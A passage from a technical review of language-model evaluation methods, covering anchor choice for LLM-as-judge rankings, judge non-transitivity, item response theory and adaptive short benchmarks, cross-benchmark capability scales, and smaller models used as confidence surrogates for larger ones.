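|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.818 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Four models tied | 0.948 | 0.662 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-4.5 | 0.957 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3 235B | GPT-4.5 | 0.965 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3 8B | o1 and o3 Mini, tied | 0.965 | 0.818 |

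No anchor was best with every judge. Agreement for Gemma 3 27B fell to 0.835 when GPT-OSS 20B was the judge, below the average for that judge. Of the open models, Qwen3 30B A3B had the highest average agreement over the five judges, about 0.936, with a range of 0.896 to 0.957.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues plotted each anchor's agreement against its place in the ranking and got an upside-down U, with the worst anchors at the two ends. A smaller test on AlpacaEval with 11 models produced the same shape. The worst anchor there was a weak model, Falcon 40B, with an agreement of 0.600. The second worst, at 0.782, was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, from the same line of models as AlpacaEval's official anchor. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B both reached 0.964.

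The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent than the evidence against o3. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model, ranked near the bottom and was one of the worst anchors. With both GPT-OSS judges, it was a better anchor than average. The ranking changed from judge to judge, so Maverick may not have been near the bottom for those two.

The results above measure how well an anchor reproduces one judge's opinions. Agreement with people was much lower. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, even the all-pairs ranking had a tau of only 0.495 with the human one. Rankings made with a single anchor ranged from 0.581 (Qwen3 32B) to 0.324 (o3), which means they put about 79% and 66% of pairs in the same order as people did. Qwen3 235B was third from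 the bottom at matching the all-pairs ranking but second from the top at matching people. There is good reason to avoid o3, which did badly on both measures, but much less reason to think that the best anchor in the first table would bring a ranking closer to human opinion.

Evaluators usually choose the judge more carefully than the anchor, but in this study the two choices had effects of similar size. The choice of anchor changed agreement with people by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge, and the choice of judge changed it by 0.18. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the anchor's importance, because the best and worst of 22 anchors will tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges.

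### Why the strongest model is a poor anchor

An anchor model helps rank two other models only on prompts where they get different results against it. If the anchor beats both or loses to both on a prompt, that prompt doesn't show which of the two is better.

Suppose a share *p* of the models beats the anchor on some prompt and the rest lose to it. The chance that two models picked at random get different results is about

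$$2p(1-p)$$

This reaches its maximum of 50% when *p* is one half. If only a tenth of the models beat the anchor, it falls to 18%, and if none do, it is zero. The formula is symmetrical, so an anchor that nearly always loses is as wasteful as one that nearly always wins. When o3 was the anchor, there were roughly 500 of the 750 prompts on which it beat every other model.

The judges in the study also said whether each win was slight or clear, which recovers some of the lost information, since one model may lose narrowly to o3 where another loses badly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore counted a prompt as informative for a pair of models if the two got different verdicts of any kind. Averaged over all pairs, 45.5% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61.1% with o3 Mini, the highest share of any anchor. This share accounted for about 59% of the variation in how well anchors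 matched the all-pairs ranking. But Gemma 3 27B was the best anchor with DeepSeek-v3 even though twelve others had a higher share than its 57.8%.

### How many prompts a ranking needs

Wasted prompts matter most when two models are close. Say that on the informative prompts, the better model gets the better verdict 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs

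$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 617$$

informative prompts. The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. To find the total number of prompts, she divides by the informative share. With o3 as the anchor, 617 divided by 0.45 is about 1,372, and Arena-Hard has 750. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the totals for larger differences too:

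| Better model's win rate | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

The benchmark has too few prompts to detect a 55% win rate with any of the anchors, but more than enough to detect 60% with all of them. By the same formula, 750 prompts are enough to detect a win rate of about 56% with o3 Mini as the anchor and about 57% with o3. A more informative anchor therefore helps distinguish closely matched models, but some are still too close to tell apart with this many prompts.

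In a simulation by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, using a statistical test that accounts for the size of each win reduced the number of prompts needed with an average anchor from 1,143 to 930. They suggest that a judge with an even finer scale of verdicts might leave fewer prompts uninformative. But Gao and colleagues found that five-level verdicts usually produced rankings that matched people's less closely than win-or-lose verdicts did, especially when the judge was an open model.

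Gao and colleagues also found that rankings agree less with people's judgments when models are close. With GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, agreement was 25 points lower on the tau scale for pairs of models within about 40 Elo points of each other than for all pairs. A 40-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 56%, which is close to the smallest difference that 750 prompts can detect. Developers often compare versions of one model that are at least this close.

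For a fixed number of comparisons, Gao and colleagues got better rankings from more prompts than from more opponents per prompt. But adding prompts doesn't make up for every poor choice of anchor. In tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, once there were around 600 prompts, rankings made with the average anchor agreed with people about as well as the all-pairs ranking did, but those made with o3 as the anchor were still far behind at 750.

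### Can a small open model be the anchor?

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B A3B did well as anchors because they were near the middle of the models being compared, not because they were small or open. Several closed models did equally well. Gemma was the smallest anchor in the study with a published size, so the results don't show how a 1-billion or 8-billion-parameter anchor would have done. If such a model lost to nearly all the others on nearly every prompt, the arithmetic above suggests it would be as poor an anchor as o3, or worse.

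The results of Lushtaku and colleagues show the opposite mismatch, small models against a strong anchor. They ran eight open models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on several benchmarks, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. Against the March 2023 GPT-4 on the older Arena-Hard, the five weakest had win rates of 24%, 20%, 13%, 7% and 1%. On the newer version, which has stronger anchors, the same five had 4%, 2%, 2%, 1% and 0%. The newer prompts are also harder, so the anchors may not be the only cause of the drop, but win rates this low barely separate the five models. An evaluator could probably rank them better by using one of the small models as the anchor.

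An anchor's rank also changes as new models come out. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) described an automatic test that compared every model with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Arena-Hard then used the first GPT-4, which was one of the strongest models when OpenAI released it. In tests by Lushtaku and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B, an open model small enough for a single graphics card, beat that GPT-4 on 81% of prompts. A strong anchor becomes middling and then weak as models improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to reselect the anchor whenever the range of models under test shifts, but changing the anchor puts new scores on a different scale from old ones.

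Open weights matter less for an anchor than for a model that supplies baseline probabilities. The judge is shown only the anchor's answers, which evaluators can generate once, store, and keep using even if the vendor retires the model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both supply these answers. Evaluators need the model itself only when they add or translate prompts, and a downloaded model is better for this because the vendor can't withdraw it.

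### When preferences go in circles

Ranking models through an anchor assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, A would beat B. But a judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for detail, and C to A for clarity. It might also favour whichever answer it reads first.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked in AlpacaEval for prompts where the judge prefers model A to B and B to C, but not A to C. It tested four groups of three models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, and the share was highest when all three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was 21% to 23% in every group. Showing each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results made non-transitive preferences less common for GPT-4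 Turbo, but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These cases mostly cancelled out over a whole benchmark. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no three in which the first beat the second overall, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. But some win rates were inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% of the time against the other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

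Small discrepancies like this can still change the order of a leaderboard. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. They take this as evidence that a single anchor is unreliable. The test is strict, though, because when two neighbouring models swap places, both count as having moved, and sampling noise alone would cause some swaps between nearly equal models.

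More recent work suggests that broken transitivity is a poor reason to reject a judge. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models judge school texts and student essays that people had already rated. They found no full circles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most of the violations involved ties, where the judge couldn't separate A from B or B from C but preferred A to C. This needn't be an error, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. *TrustJudge* (2025), which proposes a standard measure of non-transitivity, counts both these cases and full circles as violations.

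Brocai and Becker use the Bradley-Terry formula to explain why violations of transitivity do little harm. If a judge reverses its verdict on a pair, the log-likelihood of that result changes by exactly the difference between the two models' strengths. A wrong verdict on two nearly equal models therefore hardly affects the fit, and over many prompts such errors tend to average out. A wrong verdict on two very unequal models matters much more. In their tests, Gemma 3 4B broke transitivity on 27% of the sets of three school texts and GPT-5.4 nano on about 11%, yet their final rankings correlated about equally well with the human ratings (0.68 and 0.69). The judges' consistency on widely separated pairs predicted the quality of their rankings well. Non-transitivity predicted it less well, and that relationship could have been due to chance. But with only 12 combinations of judge and dataset,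 the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also used texts by people that varied widely in quality, whereas readers of a leaderboard of closely matched models often want to know about the near-ties.

### Alternatives to a single anchor

An evaluator comparing only two or three models needs no anchor. To find out whether a new training method beats an existing one, she can compare the two models directly, so the result doesn't depend on how each performs against a third. With three models, comparing every pair takes three comparisons per prompt, the same number as comparing each model with an outside anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparison in both cases.

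For a longer list of models, comparing all pairs improves the ranking somewhat. Xu and colleagues did this for 20 models and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the results. After a correction for judges' preference for long answers, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% with AlpacaEval's single anchor to 96.4%. Gao and colleagues found that with most strong judges, one GPT-4 anchor did about as well as comparing all pairs. So when the anchor suits the models being ranked, the many extra comparisons improve the ranking little.

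Using several anchors is a compromise between using one and comparing every pair of models. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) suggests it as a way to narrow margins of error, because Chatbot Arena, which compares each model with many others, separates models more clearly than tests with one anchor do. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues added anchors one at a time, in random order, agreement with the all-pairs ranking rose steadily. But agreement already averaged 0.92 with a single random anchor, compared with 0.82 when the strongest model was the anchor. Replacing a bad anchor improved agreement more than adding further anchors to a random one.

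Adaptive matching chooses each opponent based on earlier results. Xu and colleagues first compare a new model with one opponent, use the Bradley-Terry model to roughly estimate the new model's strength, and then choose a next opponent near that estimate. The number of opponents grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so a new model on a leaderboard of 20 needs five opponents instead of 19. The rankings were almost as good as those from comparing all pairs.

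Tournaments save a larger share of matches when there are more models to rank. *DR-Arena* (2026) ranks six AI research assistants with a Swiss tournament, a format used in chess that pairs players with similar records. Its four rounds take 12 matches, compared with 15 for all pairs. With 100 models, seven rounds would take 350 matches instead of 4,950. The starting order can also matter. *ArenaRL* (2026), which uses tournaments to rank a model's own answers during training, found that a knockout with seeded places did almost as well as comparing all pairs. A Swiss format did worse, possibly because it had no good initial ranking.

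Evaluators can also use opponents from an existing leaderboard. Lushtaku and colleagues take prompts and answers published by Chatbot Arena, have a model compare the target's answers with the published ones, and estimate the target's Elo rating from the results. To check how well a model can replace human voters, they had it judge 2,000 of the published contests. The ratings for 20 models were off by 54 points on average. An error that large could make one of two equal models appear to win 58% of their contests, so the method can place a model roughly but can't separate models of similar strength.

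If a ranking must use a single anchor, a small trial can rule out the worst candidates. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated each anchor's informative share from just 10 prompts and a handful of models. Their estimates correlated at 0.86 or higher with those from the full benchmark, and always placed the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative anchors.

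## Can small models' results set the difficulty scale of a test for larger ones?

Small models' results can set the scale for questions that some of the small models get right. If all of them fail a question, the evaluator learns that it is hard for them but can't tell how hard it will be for a larger model. Rankings have the same problem when an anchor model wins every match. The problem is more serious here because the questions that best separate large models are often the ones that small models fail.

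A difficulty scale lets evaluators estimate a model's score on a long test from a few dozen questions and compare models that took different tests. Measuring difficulty requires results from many models, and small open models are the cheapest source.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest measure of a question's difficulty is the share of models that get it wrong, but that share depends on which models took the test. A question that half of a group of strong models fail is probably harder than one that half of a group of weak models fail. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) rejects raw failure rates for this reason. It uses item response theory instead, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. A common version assumes that

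$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Discrimination is how steeply that chance rises with ability. A model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time if *a* is 1, and 88% of the time if *a* is 2. If *a* is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, so the question doesn't help tell them apart.

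Researchers start with a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each question. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the table most likely. Suppose that on one question, models with abilities below −1 nearly always fail, those around 0 pass half the time, and those above 1 nearly always pass. The question's difficulty must then be near 0 and its discrimination high.

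The scale has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. Researchers have to choose a zero and a unit, for example by setting the fitted models' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation of their abilities to 1.

### Estimating a score from a few questions

Once the evaluator has values for *a* and *b*, she can keep them fixed and estimate a new model's ability from its answers to a few of the questions. For example, three questions might each have a discrimination of 1, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. If the model gets the first two right and the third wrong, the ability that makes this result most likely is about 0.8.

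Three answers give only a rough estimate. How much each question adds depends on its Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an answer pins down the model's ability:

$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

The standard error of the ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information. A question at the model's own level, with *a* = 1, contributes 0.25 to that total, so 100 of them give a standard error of 0.2. A question three units above that level contributes only 0.045, so the evaluator would need about 550 of them for the same precision. The *P*(1 − *P*) term also appeared in the formula for anchors, where it is largest for opponents that win about half their matches.

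Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *tinyBenchmarks* to shorten several well-known tests. Their largest source was the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, which had results for 395 models on six tests totalling about 29,000 questions. They fitted a version of item response theory with several kinds of ability to three quarters of the models and kept the rest for checking. They then sorted each test's questions into 100 groups with similar fitted values and kept one question from each, giving more weight to those from larger groups. To estimate a new model's full score, they combined its weighted score on these questions with the fitted formula's predictions for the questions it hadn't answered.

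With 100 questions per test, the estimates were off by about 2 percentage points on average. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects and about 14,000 questions, the error exceeded 4 points for only one of the 99 models in a random test group.

The method also worked on newer models. When Maia Polo and colleagues fitted it to older models and tested it on the newest quarter, the average error on MMLU was 1.9 points. But those newer models all came out between 30 December and 18 January, so the test covered less than three weeks of progress. They warn that errors may be larger if ability rises rapidly, and recommend refitting with newer models from time to time.

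### Choosing questions during the test

*tinyBenchmarks* gives every model the same questions, some of which will be too easy or too hard for a given model. Adaptive testing, which some school and university exams use, chooses each question based on the answers so far. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models. After each answer, it estimates the model's ability and then asks the unused question with the highest Fisher information at that level. A right answer usually leads to a harder question.

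The researchers fitted *a* and *b* to the leaderboard results of 102 open models, separately for each of the six tests. They then tried the method on six other open models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, at 61 to 94 stages of each one's training. To see whether the scores reflected a general skill, they used the result on one test to predict the model's rank on another test of the same skill, such as MMLU from ARC-Challenge. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual rank, so lower is better:

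| Questions asked | Share correct, random questions | Estimated ability, random questions | Estimated ability, adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Adaptive testing helped most when the test had few questions. With 500 questions, it improved little on random selection, because even a random set contained enough questions at the right level.

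On this measure, the fixed short tests did nearly as well as the adaptive one. The 100-question sets from *tinyBenchmarks* had an average distance of 9.8, compared with 8.7 for 100 adaptive questions. metabench, another shortened benchmark based on item response theory, keeps an average of 143 questions per test and had a distance of 8.7, compared with 8.6 for the adaptive test. But the adaptive scores were much steadier from one stage of training to the next. On Hofmann and colleagues' measure of fluctuation, adaptive testing scored 6.1 and *tinyBenchmarks* 30.5. The simplest method, taking the share of correct answers on 100 random questions, was also steadier than *tinyBenchmarks*, at 19.8.

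Adaptive testing also avoided questions with wrong answer keys. Such questions tend to have low discrimination, because strong models are no more likely than weak ones to choose the "correct" answer. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while adaptive sets contained 0.01. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) has since applied the same adaptive procedure to safety tests.

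### When every small model fails

These methods depend on the fitted difficulties, and small models' results can't provide good estimates for questions far above their level. If a question has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 3, a model with an ability of 0 gets it right about 4.7% of the time, and one with an ability of −2 about 0.7%. If ten models of each kind try the question, the twenty together will average about half a correct answer, and most often none of them will get it right.

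Twenty failures are also what the evaluator would see if the question were far harder. The table compares three possible difficulties:

| Difficulty of the question | Chance that all 20 small models fail | Chance that a model with ability 4 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 73% |
| 5 | 93% | 27% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 0.2% |

The small models' results fit all three, but the difference is enormous for a strong model. The data can't even set an upper limit, because twenty failures become more likely the harder the question is. Fitting programs avoid an infinite answer by assuming that extreme difficulties are unlikely, so the difficulty they report for such a question comes largely from that assumption. Hofmann and colleagues point out that their method in effect gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that none of the fitted models solved. A new model stronger than all of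 them would soon reach those questions, and the program would have no way to choose among them.

Discrimination is just as uncertain. A model of ability 0 has a 4.7% chance of passing either a question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 or one with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5. At an ability of −2, the chances are 0.7% and 0.1%, a difference too small to detect with results from twenty models. But a model of ability 3 would pass the first question 50% of the time and the second 95% of the time.

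Guessing hides the problem on multiple-choice tests, but a third parameter in the formula can account for guessing. With four options, the models with abilities of 0 and −2 would pass the first question about 29% and 26% of the time, respectively. The column would contain about five correct answers, nearly all of them lucky guesses.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) notes that extremely difficult questions and questions that leaked into training data are both common in tests of language models. Leaked questions (contamination) cause the opposite error, making a model seem more able than it is.

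Evaluators can get more information from small models by running them many times. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* used 12 models of varied ability, with up to 32 attempts at each question. A model with a 4.7% chance of answering a question correctly will succeed at least once in 32 independent attempts about 79% of the time, though a real model may repeat the same mistake. Token probabilities may also help, because evaluators can see how much probability an open model gave the right option even when it picked a wrong one. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses probabilities together with right and wrong answers.

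Another option is to predict difficulty from a question's wording, which *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) describes as a growing line of work. These predictions still rely on patterns in questions that models have already answered, so they too may fail on much harder ones. The most reliable solution is to add stronger models to the fit, even just a few.

### How short tests fare on stronger models

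Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how much this matters. They compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full score from 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks with results for at least 84 models each. Most of the benchmarks test language, but one, ImageNet, tests whether models can recognize photographs. They first fitted each method to a random three quarters of the models and tested it on the rest. In a second experiment, they fitted it to the weakest half and tested it on the strongest 30%.

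The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods:

| Method | Targets similar to the reference models | Targets stronger than the reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression, using the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| The estimate from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Prediction with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

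The regression learns how reference models' answers to the 50 questions relate to their full scores. It was the best method for models similar to the reference models, but for stronger ones its error was nearly three times that of a random sample. Going from 50 to 200 questions cut the random sample's error on strong models from 4.6 to 2.0 points, but the regression's error fell only from 12.8 to 11.1 because the relationship it had learned from weak models didn't hold for strong ones.

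The *tinyBenchmarks* method held up much better, probably because it gives weight to the target's actual score on the chosen questions. It still lost its whole advantage over a random sample, so fitting it would not have helped an evaluator judge a new leading model.

AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method that still beat random sampling on average. It predicts the target's result on every question from the reference models' results, then corrects the prediction using the questions the target answered. Suppose a target answers 50 questions from a 1,000-question test and gets 60% right. The predictions average 55% for those 50 questions and 50% for the other 950, which suggests the sample was about 5 points too easy, so the method lowers the estimate from 60% to about 55%. If the predictions are poor, this adjustment helps little, but it doesn't consistently push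 the estimate in one direction.

With strong targets, AIPW beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but with 200 questions both had an average error of 2.0 points. For these targets, a random sample of twice the size beats every method and is the simplest choice. Zhang and colleagues say this is also true when the targets resemble the reference models, but their averages don't support that. In that case, a random sample of 100 questions had an average error of 3.3 points, while the best method had 2.7 with 50.

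Newer methods try to flag predictions that are likely to fail. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts whole benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, and uses disagreement between predictors, among other signs, to estimate how reliable each prediction is. Disagreement can miss errors, because predictors fitted to the same weak models may all make the same mistake.

### Linking weak models to strong ones

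A weak model and a strong one can share a scale, even if no single test suits both, as long as models in between connect them. Suppose a small model scores 27% on an easy test and a medium one scores 73%. With a discrimination of 1, the medium model is two units more able. If the medium model scores 27% on a hard test and a large model scores 73%, the large model is two units above the medium one and four above the small one. Comparing the small and large models directly would be harder, because the large model would score about 95% on the easy test and the small one about 5% on the hard test, and small errors in such extreme scores have a large effect on the ability estimates.

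Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a chain at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The same method underlies the organisation's Capabilities Index. It uses nearly the same formula as item response theory, but with a benchmark in place of each question:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is the discrimination parameter. Because the researchers used average scores, they could include benchmarks that publish no results for individual questions. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They required each model to have scores on at least four benchmarks so that the benchmarks would overlap.

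To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The published index uses different units. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Each link in the chain adds error, so four links with independent standard errors of 0.3 units give a chain with a standard error of 0.6. A wrong slope is worse because it stretches or shrinks part of the scale. In the example above, if the hard test's slope were really 2, the large model would be only one unit above the medium one.

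Difficulty is hard to estimate at the top of the scale, as it is for a question that every small model fails. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them and most scores lay on the flat part of the curve. Those estimates also had the widest margins of error. At the bottom of the scale, data are sparse. In the main analysis, which starts in 2023, the leading models gained 0.55 units a year. Adding about 100 earlier scores lowered this estimate to 0.42.

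Other changes made less difference. The researchers ran 100 trials, dropping a random group of benchmarks in each, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of them. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale also had little effect on the results.

These checks don't settle whether one number can describe a model. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. If a chain runs through coding tests at one point and image tests at another, a change of subject may therefore look like a change in ability.

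Small open models are useful in such a chain because evaluators can still run them on tests written years later, whereas a vendor may have withdrawn a commercial model of the same age. But small models can connect only the tests on which they score well above the minimum, so connecting harder tests requires stronger models.

### Questions kept because a model failed them

Test writers often make a benchmark harder by running a model on a large pool of questions and discarding those it gets right. This biases the benchmark against that model. Suppose two models each get 60% of 1,000 questions right, and the writers keep the 400 that the first model failed. If the second model failed 250 of those, it scores 37.5% on the new test, while the first scores zero. A close relative of the first model, which shares more of its mistakes, would also score too low.

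Some of the first model's failures were bad luck, so its score will rise if it takes the new test again. Suppose it has an 80% chance of answering each of 500 original questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of the other 500. It will fail about 100 of the easier questions and 300 of the harder ones, and on a second attempt at those 400 it will get about half right. Its score will rise by about 50 points even though the model hasn't changed. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the questions on one run and scoring the model on another, but the test will still be biased against the model and its relatives.

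Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. If 30 of the 1,000 answer keys are wrong, a strong model might fail those 30 questions and only 20 others. A test made from those 50 questions would have wrong keys for 60% of them. Small models' results can't reveal this, because small models fail both very hard questions and broken ones. Someone has to check the answers by hand or wait to see whether stronger models pass.

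A harder test can be less suited to the models that take it. Hofmann and colleagues tested their six models on a published set of 1,848 of the harder MMLU questions. The average distance between predicted and actual rank was 14.5, compared with 8.3 when their program chose the same number of questions to suit each model.

Filtering the questions with several unrelated models spreads the bias more evenly, and leaving those models out of the final ranking removes the most obvious unfairness. Keeping a random sample of the unfiltered questions also lets the evaluator check whether the models rank in the same order on both sets.

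## Can a smaller model tell whether a larger one's answer is right?

A smaller model can help find the answers a larger model most likely got wrong. It is much less reliable as a grader, and unless it has something to check the answers against, its mistakes can cause two strong models to be ranked in the wrong order.

Evaluators use smaller models to check a larger model's answers in two ways. They can have the smaller model answer the same questions and use its token probabilities in place of the larger model's confidence, which isn't available. Researchers call a smaller model used this way a surrogate. Evaluators can also use the smaller model as a judge that grades the larger model's answers.

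### Borrowing another model's confidence

In 2023, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 gave users answers without token probabilities. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, tried to fill the gap with Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model from Meta:

1. GPT-4 answers a multiple-choice question and states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.
2. Llama answers the same question without seeing GPT-4's answer.
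3. The probability that Llama gives to its own answer becomes the confidence score for GPT-4's answer.
4. In a combined version, the score is a weighted average of GPT-4's stated confidence and Llama's probability.

The score in step 3 shows how sure Llama is about the question, even when the two models chose different options.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets, with up to 250 questions from each. Their main measure sorts the answers from most to least confident, finds the accuracy of the top answer, the top two, the top three and so on, and averages the results. Suppose a model gets three of four questions right. If its wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the accuracies are 100%, 100%, 100% and 75%, which average 94%. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the average is 48%. With random confidence scores, this measure equals the model's accuracy, which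 was 73.5% for GPT-4. The paper calls it AUC, but it is not the AUC used for membership inference, which is in the table's last column:

| Source of the confidence score | Average accuracy of the most confident answers | Chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 73.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 82.1% | 65.7% |
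| Stated confidence and Llama | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Stated confidence, sampled repeatedly | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| Repeated sampling and Llama | 84.6% | 74.1% |

Llama's probabilities beat GPT-4's stated confidence on 9 of the 12 datasets by the first measure, but were hardly better on average by the second. The best result, 84.6%, also required asking GPT-4 several times per question, so it is only partly due to the surrogate.

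Llama was most useful for breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half the questions, so those answers could not be ranked by its confidence alone. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave Llama's probability a weight of only 0.1%, which did little more than order the tied answers, the first measure rose from 80.5% to 83.0%. A newer model that states its confidence in finer steps might gain less from a surrogate.

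### When a weaker model's confidence carries over

A surrogate helps because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others. The correlation between the questions GPT-4 got right and those Llama 2 70B got right was 0.39. It was 0.19 for Llama 2 13B, which answered only 47% of the questions correctly. Even so, combining the 13B model with GPT-4's stated confidence gave about two thirds of the improvement that the 70B model gave.

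The confidence has to come from the surrogate's probabilities, because small models are poor at describing their own limits. Ranking Llama 2 70B's answers by the confidence it stated in words put right answers above wrong ones 54.8% of the time, compared with 73.8% when ranking by its probabilities. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to predict, before answering, whether a judge would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The smaller models typically did no better than guessing, though most improved when told which grade they had usually earned on each dataset.

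Llama's probabilities became less informative as the target got stronger. They ranked right answers above wrong ones 70.8% of the time for GPT-3.5, the least accurate target, 67.1% for Claude 1.3, and 65.7% for GPT-4, the most accurate. Three targets are too few to establish a trend, but there is good reason to expect one. Suppose a surrogate has low confidence on 1,000 questions and a much stronger target gets 950 of them right. The surrogate's low confidence can't show which 50 the target got wrong.

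A surrogate also fails when it shares a false belief with the target, because it is then confident about a question that the target gets wrong. This may be why Llama did badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Llama's probabilities ranked GPT-4's right answers above GPT-4's wrong ones only about 54% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4's stated confidence.

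### The base model as a surrogate

If the target is an open model, its own base model may be a better surrogate. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, tends to make it overconfident. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the base model to score the finished model's answer. The base model reads the question and the answer, and the confidence score is the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens. Unlike Llama in the 2023 study, the base model scores the target's own answer. But it is the same size as the target, so the method still requires running a large model.

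Tan and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions. The average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.287 when the models stated their confidence in words and 0.164, or 43% lower, with the base model's confidence. The improvement varied by question set. For Llama 3.1 8B, the base model reduced the error of the target's own probabilities from 0.17 to 0.03 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only from 0.53 to 0.30 on SQuAD, another set of factual questions. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the error on TriviaQA fell from 0.21 to 0.04.

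Known right answers can reduce the error more than a base model can. Temperature scaling uses them to choose a temperature for the target's probabilities, and it reduced Llama 3.1 8B's error on SQuAD to 0.09. But a temperature chosen on one dataset may not suit another. When Tan and colleagues applied it to a new dataset, the error rose by 0.089 on average. A version of their own method that uses less compute learns to imitate the base model without right answers, and it did about as well on new datasets as on the original one.

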